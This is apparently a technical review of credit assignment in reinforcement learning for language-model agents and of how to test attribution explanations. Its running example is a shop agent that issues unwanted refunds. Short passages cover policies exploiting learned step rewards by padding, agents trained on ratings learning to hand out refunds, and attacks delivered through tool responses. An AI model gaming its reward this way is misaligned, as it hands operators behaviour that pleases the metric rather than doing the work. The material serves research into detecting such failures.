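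In reinforcement learning, the return is the sum of the rewards in a run. *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes the usual setting for language models: the state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and every reward before the end is zero. The return $R$ is then just the final score, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction

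$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

$J$ is the average return, and the gradient on the right is the change in the weights that makes token $a_t$ more probable. The baseline $b$ estimates the expected return. Subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy and, if $b$ doesn't depend on the token the model chose, leaves the average update unchanged. The sum covers only tokens the model wrote, so tool results get no credit.

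The ideal weight for a token or step is its advantage, the change in expected return once the model has taken it:

$$A(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s].$$

If the model succeeds 60% of the time from some point and 75% of the time after a particular step, that step has an advantage of 0.15. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict these expectations. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) needs no critic. It runs the model several times on the same task and compares the rewards. In the version that Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) give in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, run $i$ gets

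$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}.$$

Suppose the shop trains its agent on the question about order 4417, and the reward is 1 if the agent gives the right delivery date without issuing a refund.

| Run | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order, checks the weather, gives the right date | 1 | +1.73 |
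| 2 | Looks up the order, issues a refund | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Looks up the order, misreads the date | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Asks for an order number the customer has already given | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful run gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and the others get $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The useless weather check gets the same +1.73 as the final answer, while the correct lookups in runs 2 and 3 get −0.58. If all four runs had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

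These errors tend to cancel over many groups, because useless calls also appear in failed runs, but this can take a large number of runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), cites a coding setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. According to *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), if the contributions of $K$ memory operations add up and are uncorrelated, the signal-to-noise ratio for each operation falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. With 64 operations, the ratio is an eighth of what it would be with one.

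Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If only one of eight runs succeeds, that run gets +2.65, but if four succeed, each gets +1. Feng and colleagues therefore also test a version without the division.

### Rollouts from the middle of a run

*VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of an intermediate point in a mathematical solution by sampling several rollouts from that point and averaging their rewards. The average after a step minus the average before it estimates the step's advantage. PPO's critic is meant to estimate the same values, but *VinePPO* found that the critic barely beat random guessing at ranking candidate steps.

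In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared rollouts with a trained critic as ways to rank messages in a two-agent team, where one agent plans a mathematical solution and the other writes it out. They sampled alternative messages at the same point and ranked them by average reward over four rollouts each. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with one based on 16 fresh rollouts per message, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such 16-rollout rankings. A critic trained on the same rollouts reached 0.29, and four times as much training data didn't close the gap.

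Once trained, however, the critic needs no rollouts, which take a lot of computation and setup for agents. Running four rollouts at each of 64 turns would mean 256 partial runs to assign credit within one full run, and each would need the files, databases and web pages restored to their state at that turn.

### Runs that pass through the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, avoids extra rollouts by looking for states that recur in the runs GRPO has already collected. It groups all actions taken from the same state, such as the same page of search results, and compares what followed. It discounts the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every remaining step, so slower routes to success count for less. Each action's credit is the run's GRPO advantage plus the action's advantage within its group.

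In their illustration, one shopping agent clicks the second item on a results page, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. Another agent clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. With an invented discount of 0.9 per step and no division by the standard deviation, the numbers are:

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Advantage within the group |
|---|---|---|
| First item (correct) | 0.90 | +0.36 |
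| Second item (wrong) | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The scores rank the actions correctly, but clicking the wrong item still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from the mistake. This does little harm in training, where the better action is reinforced more strongly. But someone who read the score as an explanation would conclude that clicking the wrong item helped.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GiGPO had a success rate of 90.8% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rates were 72.8% for GiGPO and 66.1% for GRPO. On a smaller model, GiGPO's additional calculation took 0.54 seconds of a training iteration of about 363 seconds. That is about 0.15%, which is negligible but higher than the "less than 0.002%" that the paper gives.

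GiGPO depends on exact matches between states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, but two customer conversations rarely contain the same words. *STAPO* (2026) matches free text by similarity. *TRCA* (2026) matches on fields such as the type of page or tool, and assigns no step-level credit when a group is too small to compare. Two agents on the same page may also have different histories in their prompts, which can bias the comparison, as *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out. Looser matching makes this problem worse. For instance, "next page" is sensible for an agent that has already rejected every item on the current page.

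### Learned step rewards

A third model, called a process reward model, can also score each step, so that training needs neither rollouts nor matching states. Zhang describes several ways to train one for agents. AgentPRM predicts the final reward after each step and is trained to move each prediction closer to the next one. It reportedly needed about an eighth as much data as a model trained on rollout labels. SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress $p_t$ between 0 and 1 and credits each step with the increase $p_t - p_{t-1}$. Prefix gain similarly measures the increase in an action's probability. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) presents iStar, which gives a step a high score if the newly trained reward model assigns it a higher probability than the old policy did.

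A learned reward is a prediction, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores the steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, where the last step contains an error, and scores the two steps of a correct solution 0.9 and 0.9. If training adds up the scores, the flawed solution gets 2.8 and the correct one 1.8, so the policy learns to pad its work with safe steps. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, which gives the flawed solution 0.1 and the correct one 0.9. This removes the reward for padding, but training can still reward a bad step that the reward model scores highly.

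### Credit by attention flow

FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues presented in June 2026 in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, takes credit from the network's own attention weights. It builds a graph in which $W_{ik}$ is the average attention that a later token $k$ pays to token $i$ in the middle layers. Many paths in this graph end in remarks that never reach the answer, so the method first computes how much of each token's influence gets there:

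$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)},$$

with $h = 1$ at the end point. For example, a token might have a weight of 0.6 to an abandoned idea ($h = 0$), 0.2 to a calculation ($h = 0.5$) and 0.1 to the answer ($h = 1$). Its own $h$ is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, and its new weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The new weights always add up to 1, so nothing leaks away on long paths. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and multiplies the GRPO credit of the 40% of tokens with the most flow by 1.5.

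Giving extra weight to selected tokens during training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 39.4% to 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, with outputs of up to about 1,000 tokens. Giving the extra weight to random tokens reached only 39.6%, so the choice of tokens matters. With longer outputs, the gain grew for the 4-billion-parameter model, but for Qwen3-8B it fell from 4.0 points to about 2 at 8,000 tokens. These results only partly support the paper's claim that the advantage grows with output length.

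The scores have some causal support. When Dong and colleagues blocked attention to the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and regenerated, the answer changed in 45.9% of cases, against 14.9% for the lowest-scoring 20% and 29.5% for random tokens. But the high-flow tokens are often punctuation, line breaks and repeated symbols. Applying the method to these structural tokens alone brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 38.8%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 39.4% for the full method, so they account for about three-quarters of the full method's gain over GRPO. The network may well gather information at a full stop, but pointing to one doesn't explain to a user why the model chose an answer.

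Accuracy is also sensitive to the weighting. A factor of 2 instead of 1.5 reduced accuracy to 33.3%, below ordinary GRPO. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that FlowTracer needs a clearly located answer and doesn't yet cover runs with tool calls.

### Credit among agents

Chen and colleagues apply the rollout method to whole messages in a team of agents. Their method, C3, samples several messages from one agent at the same point, lets the rest of the team finish after each, and compares the messages' average rewards. They trained the two-agent team five times with C3 and five times with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 82.8% with C3 and 74.5% with MAGRPO, under a tight limit of 512 tokens. On the easier GSM8K, both reached 93.4%.

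Credit became harder to estimate in some of the longer workflows. Chen and colleagues split the rollouts for the opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages similarly. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent team and 0.01 in a chain of ten agents. More rollouts would reduce the noise, which had roughly doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the result in the longer chain.

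Other methods remove an agent altogether. SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), combines the team's reward with a Shapley-style score for each agent and a separate reward for tool use. Zhang reports that SHARP improved on its multi-agent baselines by an average of 14.1%. Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of having that agent, not whether a particular message was better than the one it would usually send. If the lookup agent in the refund team is removed, for example, the decision agent receives no policy and may fail for that reason. Extra rollouts don't change what the comparison measures.

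### Reasoning, tools, arguments and memory

GiGPO treats everything the model writes in one turn as a single action, so the reasoning, the choice of tool and the arguments all share one step-level score. A program can score them separately by cutting the text between any two tokens and running rollouts from that point. Suppose rollouts succeed 50% of the time from just before a tool call, 70% once the agent has named the order system, and 10% once it has filled in the wrong order number. The choice of tool then has an advantage of +0.2, and the order number has an advantage of −0.6. A single score of −0.4 for the whole call would discourage the right choice of tool along with the wrong number.

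Some methods assign credit by type of content. *MemPO* (2026) splits each step into memory, thinking, tool call and response, and gives memory its own credit. *TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to decide how much of each tool's output to keep in its context. A small network predicts the later harm from shortening each output, such as having to call the tool again. The method subtracts this estimate from the tokens saved, so errors in the estimate make the credit less accurate.

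Memory writes are harder to credit because their effect may come many sessions later. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* deletes a stored entry and has the agent answer again, so, like leave-one-out, it handles duplicated facts poorly. *Memory-R2* (2026) addresses the unfairness of comparing runs whose memory stores have diverged. According to Zhang, it reruns them from matched memory states. *MemQ* (2026) records which memories the agent had retrieved when it wrote a new one, and passes credit back along that chain. If the shop rewarded high ratings, a refund that earned one would raise the score of the note about top ratings and of older notes that had contributed to that note.

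### The same quantity as resampling

Resampling estimates a sentence's advantage when the reward is the outcome being explained. For example, the reward $R$ could be 1 when the agent issues a refund and 0 otherwise. The refund rate among rollouts that start just after a sentence, minus the rate among rollouts that start just before it, is then an unbiased estimate of that sentence's advantage.

Counterfactual importance adds a filter that discards rollouts in which the model writes much the same sentence again. Let $q$ be the probability that it does so, $p$ the refund rate with the sentence and $p'$ the rate with a different one. If sentences with the same meaning have the same effect, the rate before the cut is $qp + (1-q)p'$, and therefore

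$$A = p - \big[qp + (1-q)p'\big] = (1-q)(p - p').$$

In the earlier example, the refund rate was 80% with the sentence and 50% with a different one. If the model writes that sentence 60% of the time, its advantage is $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. If the model writes it 99% of the time, the advantage is only 0.003. Reinforcing a sentence the model almost always writes has little effect. Replacing the sentence would still lower the refund rate by 30 points, which is the figure an analyst needs when looking for a way to prevent the refund.

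Advantage is also defined only for the model's own actions. Suppose the agent sends a request to a memory store that always returns the note about top ratings. The expected refund rate is already 60% once the request is made, and the note's arrival doesn't change it, so any credit goes to the request. Someone explaining the refund can instead measure the note's effect by comparing it with a neutral note, which shows a difference of 55 percentage points.

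### Right on average or right about one run

Training adds up a very large number of updates, so a credit estimate can be useful even if it is badly wrong for a single token. With four rollouts on each side of a comparison and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 35 percentage points. Averaging 10,000 independent estimates reduces it to about 0.35 points. An explanation of one run can't average out errors across training in this way, because it uses only the estimates for that run.

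*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much estimates of a token's effect change when the measurement is repeated. The experiment used school mathematics problems and examined points where the second most probable token was at least about a third as probable as the first. Matteson forced each of the two tokens in turn, sampled four continuations of each, and estimated the effect as the difference in success rates. When the identical requests were sent again with the same random seeds, 15% of the estimates switched between positive, negative and zero. When the program instead fed the text back in as a new prompt, as most published methods do, 34% switched. Tiny rounding differences caused these changes.

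The average error from feeding the text back in was close to zero, so it would hardly affect training. But when Matteson selected the tokens with the largest effects, as a researcher looking for the critical ones would, only 68% of the tokens chosen by either procedure appeared in both lists. The overlap between two identical passes was 84%. Software that fixes the order of the calculations removed every disagreement. This makes an estimate repeatable, but the estimate still rests on only four rollouts.

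Whether a credit signal can serve as an explanation therefore depends on how training obtained it. Zhang ranks reruns from a restored state as the strongest evidence and the predictions of critics and language-model judges as the weakest. Logs alone may not show even whether a choice helped or hurt. For example, an agent might pick one of two search tools according to a server status that the log doesn't record, and succeed in every run. The first tool might have worked in every run while the second would have failed in some, or the reverse. Both possibilities produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish them.

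Rollout-based credit can explain a run if the analyst re-estimates it with enough rollouts for the steps in question. The other signals are better used to choose which steps to test, except GRPO's, which can't help with that choice because it is the same for every token in the run.

### What a misassigned reward teaches

The weather check in run 1 doesn't affect the reward, so on average the updates make it neither more nor less likely. A few lucky runs early in training can still make it common, and no later reward removes it. A small penalty for each tool call would remove it. Zhang describes a more damaging pattern that RAGEN, a study of agent training, calls the "echo trap". Agents trained with a single reward per run began to repeat themselves, for example by calling the same tool with the same arguments. Zhang attributes this to updates too noisy to distinguish useful actions from redundant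 ones, but treats it as one study's finding and not a general law.

More runs or finer credit can reduce that kind of error, but they can't correct a reward for the wrong thing. If the shop rewarded high customer ratings and refunds raised them, GRPO would reinforce every token of a run with a refund, including the sentence that justified it. Rollouts from intermediate states would correctly credit the decision to refund with raising the rating. Training on that credit would teach the agent to give refunds sooner, and the shop would lose 60 euros more often.

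## Checking whether an attribution is right

An explanation of the refund can be convincing but wrong. If the shop wrongly attributes the refund to the note about top ratings, it will delete the note and expect the refunds to stop. Researchers have six main ways to check such a claim, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The order assumes the checks are done with equal care, since a careful test with a planted cause is better evidence than a careless repair.

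| Check | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | The method picks what an informed reader would pick |
| Recovery of a planted cause | The method can find a cause that someone inserted on purpose |
| Deletion and insertion curves | The ranking fits the way the recorded output's probability changes as text disappears or returns |
| Agreement between independent methods | The result doesn't depend on one method's assumptions |
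| Prediction of an unseen intervention | The explanation holds for an edit that played no part in producing it |
| A repair that works on new runs | The explanation supports a change that prevents the behaviour elsewhere |

### Labels

Hit@k is the share of runs in which the labelled unit is among a method's first $k$ choices. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also gives partial credit for lower positions. If $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the labelled unit in run $i$, and there are $N$ runs,

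$$\text{Hit@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\text{rank}_i \le k], \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}.$$

For example, a method that ranks the labelled unit first, second and fourth in three runs has a Hit@1 of 33% and an MRR of $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58$.

Neither number means much without the length of the runs. A random ranking has an expected MRR of 0.41 with six units but only 0.05 with a hundred. Jin and colleagues also report an AUC that pools the steps of all failed runs, which can be high even when the method's first choices are wrong. In runs of 50 steps, a method that always ranks the labelled step fifth places it above 45 of the other 49 steps, so its AUC is 0.92 although its Hit@1 is zero.

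The larger problem is that a label records what a reader finds plausible, which may not be the actual cause. A reader of the refund transcript would probably mark the note as the cause. If the shop's rule about satisfied customers had actually caused the refund, a method that correctly identified the rule would score worse. Adding readers doesn't solve this, because they all read the same text.

Language models wrote many of the labels in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, so a tested model could also score well by making the same mistakes. Suppose the annotating model tends to pick suspicious-looking messages and therefore labels the wrong unit in 20% of runs. A tested model with the same bias could score 100%, while a method that was always right would score 80%. Editing the labelled unit in a sample of runs and rerunning the agent would show how often the labels are wrong.

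### Planted causes

An experimenter who inserts the cause knows where it is. Pan and colleagues call the measure they used for variable tracking the recovery rate. With the tokens of the known cause as key tokens, it is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{|\text{key tokens} \cap \text{top 10\%}|}{|\text{key tokens}|}.$$

If eight of a prompt's 200 tokens are key, and six of them are among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, the recovery rate is 75%.

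Inserted text doesn't always affect what the agent does, however. An agent that would have issued the refund anyway may ignore the planted note, and a low score for the note is then correct. The experimenter therefore has to run the agent with and without the note and keep only the cases where the behaviour changes. Adding a decoy, such as an equally conspicuous note that doesn't change the behaviour, would also show whether a method finds causes or just unusual text.

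Planted causes also tend to be easier to find than natural ones. A planted instruction sits in one place and usually stands out, whereas a hint can bias many small choices throughout the reasoning. A method that recovers every planted instruction can still miss that kind of influence.

An apparent finding about agents can also come from where a benchmark's designers planted the attacks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, to find out which channel delivers the attacks that lead to unsafe actions. Of the 266 labelled task pairs, 225 delivered the attack through an online service's response and 41 through a local file. They conclude that the data can't separate the effect of the benchmark's design from how the agents responded. Testing the same malicious text in both channels would separate the two.

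### Deletion and insertion curves

When nobody knows the true cause, researchers often remove text in order of its attribution score, highest first, and measure how quickly the recorded output becomes improbable. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use this test on VTRACE, a method that traces answers about pictures back through the reasoning to words and parts of the image. They keep the model's response fixed, divide the input tokens into up to 20 groups from highest to lowest score, and remove one group after another, replacing words with a padding token and blurring parts of the image.

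Let $f_k$ be the probability of the response after $k$ of $K$ removals (for long responses, Yuan and colleagues use a per-token average). The deletion score RISE is the area under the rescaled curve

$$r_k = \frac{f_k - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}, \qquad \text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K}\Big[\frac{r_0 + r_K}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} r_k\Big].$$

A low score is good because it means the response depended on the highest-ranked text. Insertion starts from the fully altered input and restores the groups in the same order, so a high insertion score is good.

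The table uses invented numbers to show the deletion test on the refund run. The target is the choice of the refund tool, and the tool definitions stay in place. Ranking A puts the reasoning first and the note second, and Ranking B swaps them. Both rankings end with the order record and the opening message.

| Units removed | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| One | 24% | 96% |
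| Two | 1% | 1% |
| Three | 1% | 1% |
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Deletion score | 0.19 | 0.38 |

For ranking A, the rescaled values are 1, 0.245, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the score is $(0.5 + 0.265)/4 = 0.19$, and ranking A does much better than ranking B on the deletion test. Yet when the agent reruns from the memory onwards, the note raises the refund rate from 5% to 60%, so ranking B would be more useful to the shop. The deletion test can't detect this effect because it removes the note but leaves the recorded reasoning in place.

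RISE uses only the order of the scores. A variant called MAS, which Walker and Ewetz also use, adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the change in probability. Suppose the reasoning has 40% of the total score in ranking A. Removing it leaves 60% of the score but only 24.5% of the rescaled probability, so MAS adds the difference, about 0.36, to the curve at that point.

Yuan and colleagues also prevent the deletion curve from rising. If removing a group makes the response more probable, the curve stays flat. This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it hides text that made the response less probable.

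#### Text the model never meets

Deleting a tool's reply leaves a request with no answer, and the target's probability may fall for that reason alone. Deleting an irrelevant reply of similar length gives a rough estimate of this effect.

A gentler test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favours methods with high average scores, because it keeps more of the text for them. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives their square roots, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the test keeps an average of one word for the first method and 1.8 for the second.

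Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes the expected share of kept words equal across methods. Squaring the second set turns it into the first, so the two methods tie, as they should. With this correction, no method was consistently best at identifying words sufficient to preserve the output. Their tests covered classification and open-ended generation, so the size of the bias on long agent runs is unknown. The gentler test also doesn't fully solve the original problem, because it replaces a dropped word's input vector with zeros, which don't occur in the model's ordinary use either.

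*LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, includes a check that leaves no hole in the text. It removes a step and everything after it:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ the reasoning steps. The model did write the remaining steps in that order, although it didn't answer at that point. The disadvantage is that the score covers step $i$ and all later steps together, so it can't show that step $i$ mattered by itself.

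#### When the method and the test share a mask

Wei and colleagues test AttriCoT's rankings with the same kind of deletion that produced its scores, removing up to 20% of the earlier sentences. AttriCoT's top-ranked sentence is the one whose removal causes the largest fall, and the first point of the test curve measures that same fall, so no other method can do better there. The later points are a fairer test because they measure the effect of removing several sentences together. Replacing sentences instead of deleting them would be fairer still.

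VTRACE has a similar overlap between method and test. To decide how much credit to give images and words overall, it replaces each kind of input with padding and measures the damage. The test uses the same padding for words. Without the credit step, VTRACE's average deletion score on images and words together worsened from 0.187 to 0.200, compared with about 0.22 for the best competing method on each benchmark. The overlap can therefore explain only part of the lead.

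The image-only test avoids the overlap because it blurs the picture and the adjustment doesn't change how image parts rank against each other. VTRACE still improved the deletion score on this test by 9.3%. The evaluation is also stronger because Yuan and colleagues kept the model's wrong answers and reported them separately. VTRACE scored best on those too, which matters to anyone investigating an error.

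#### Testing the metrics themselves

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checks metrics for chains of thought against an outside criterion, the order of models by faithfulness according to labels of what their chains mention. It tests whether each metric gives the same order without those labels. One metric, which blocks attention and uses KL divergence to measure whether the chain was necessary, was biased. The paper advises against using it alone to judge which model is more faithful, and relies mainly on gradient-based metrics.

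That is useful evidence against trusting a single metric. But the outside criterion records only what chains mention, so a metric of causal effect may differ from it without being wrong.

### Agreement between methods

Agreement between two methods is less informative the more assumptions they share. Leave-one-out and attention suppression both keep the recorded reasoning fixed, so both would wrongly give the note in the refund run almost no credit.

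Agreement between leave-one-out and resampling is stronger evidence, because resampling doesn't share that assumption. Disagreement can also help, since a note that scores near zero on leave-one-out and high on resampling probably acts through the reasoning.

### Predicting an edit nobody has tried

For this check, the analyst writes down the expected effect of an edit before making it. Suppose an attribution assigns nearly all the credit to the note and almost none to the rule about satisfied customers. The analyst predicts that replacing the note with a neutral one will lower the refund rate from 60% to about 5%, and that removing the rule will leave it near 60%. In the new runs, the rate is 6% with the neutral note and 20% without the rule. The note is a real cause, but the attribution didn't show that its effect is much smaller without the rule.

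An edit used to check an attribution must differ from the edits that produced the scores. If the analyst ranked the units by deleting them and rerunning the agent, deleting the top unit again only checks whether the estimate is repeatable. If that unit is a note in a customer's case, rewording it or moving it to another customer's case tests more than repeatability.

Chance can easily produce an apparent success. With 100 runs on each side and a refund rate near 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true fall of 10 points takes about 400 runs on each side. Testing many units makes a false success more likely. If an analyst tests 100 units that have no effect, each against its own 100 control runs, the largest apparent fall will typically be about 17 points. The analyst therefore needs to retest the top-ranked unit on new runs.

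*Bridge Evidence* (2026) shows why a test on the finished text can't replace this one. The study deletes one of ten documents a search agent retrieved, keeps everything before that point and lets the agent continue. It repeats this for every document at every search step. A static measure of how useful a document was did not predict the document's causal effect on the rest of the run.

The paper attributes every later difference to the deleted document. That is right only if the agent would have repeated its original run had the document not been deleted. Rerunning the agent from the same point with the document left in would test this.

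### A repair on new runs

For the shop, the most convincing test is to remove the note and watch how the agent handles new customers with late parcels. If unwanted refunds become rare, the explanation has proved useful beyond the run that prompted it.

A successful repair can still rest on a wrong explanation. Disabling the refund tool would stop every unwanted refund, whatever the cause, but it would also block the refunds customers are entitled to. The shop should therefore count both unwanted and legitimate refunds, and compare the result with a placebo repair, such as removing a different note. It should also test the repair under conditions that the original run didn't include. The steering repair for the web agent, for instance, lost about a third of its effect when the action list changed format.

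Another test is whether attributions can improve training, and it also needs a placebo. Yuan and colleagues gave extra weight to the 40% of response tokens that VTRACE scored highest. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 63.99% to 65.27%, although it fell slightly on two of them. They don't report a run that gave the same extra weight to randomly chosen tokens, so the gain may not come from VTRACE's choice of tokens.

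### What a benchmark for internal explanations would need

According to Aghzal and colleagues, nobody has built an interpretability benchmark for agents. A task and a model are enough for a short prompt, but an agent benchmark would also have to specify:

- an environment, such as a set of websites, which experimenters can restore to the same state;
- a distribution of trajectories, so that a result doesn't depend on one unusual run;
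- known causes, covering both the failure and what triggered it;
- a definition of a correct explanation, with ways to measure whether it is faithful, complete and useful.

Known causes to check attributions against are the hardest thing to obtain. Aghzal and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures, such as a malformed argument, from trajectory-level failures, in which every output may look reasonable while the agent drifts from its goal. A program can detect a malformed argument, but there is no obvious step at which drift begins. In their web-agent study, the data didn't show which input the agent had relied on for a decision, so they had no correct answer to grade an explanation against.

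One option would be to train a model to issue refunds whenever its memory mentions ratings. Researchers would then know the trigger but not the internal mechanism, because training determines how the network implements the behaviour. They would therefore need to test the three criteria separately. An explanation is faithful if changing the mechanism it names changes the behaviour as predicted. It is complete if little of the behaviour remains when that mechanism is turned off. It is useful if engineers can use it to prevent the failure without damaging other behaviour.

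### Is behavioural testing enough?

Some people argue that agents don't need internal explanations. The shop can change the note and rerun the agent to see whether the note matters, and it can train the agent on better examples without knowing how the network works. Internal methods have also had mixed results, even on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Aghzal and colleagues agree that behavioural tests are necessary, but argue that such tests miss rare failures and can't show why an agent fails. They also argue that engineers who knew which mechanisms commit an agent to a plan could monitor them and intervene before it acts. They add that training can damage a model's internal representations in ways that behavioural tests miss.

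The point about rare failures is sound, but a monitor also needs examples to learn from. The web-agent probe was trained on 1,433 actions from a dataset in which about a third were hallucinated. To get enough examples of a rare failure, engineers would have to provoke it, and nobody has shown that a monitor trained on provoked failures would catch natural ones. Behavioural testing is enough to decide whether to delete the note. Internal methods could add most when the trigger is something nobody has thought to test, but the evidence for them is weakest in those cases.

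### A checklist for an attribution report

| Item | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One exact action or outcome, with a fixed rule for detecting it | "The run failed" |
| Contrast | A plausible alternative, such as replying with the delivery date | The cause of the refund, with no alternative stated |
| Access | The acting model and version, and whether the analyst had its raw reasoning, its weights and a replayable environment | Conclusions about hidden reasoning drawn from a summary or another model |
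| Samples | The number of runs with and without each edit, and how many units the analyst tested | One edited run with a different outcome |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the effects, and how often an unedited replay matches the original run | A precise ranking of units whose intervals overlap |
| Intervention test | A prediction made in advance and tested on fresh runs, with an unedited control | Only a deletion score on the recorded text |
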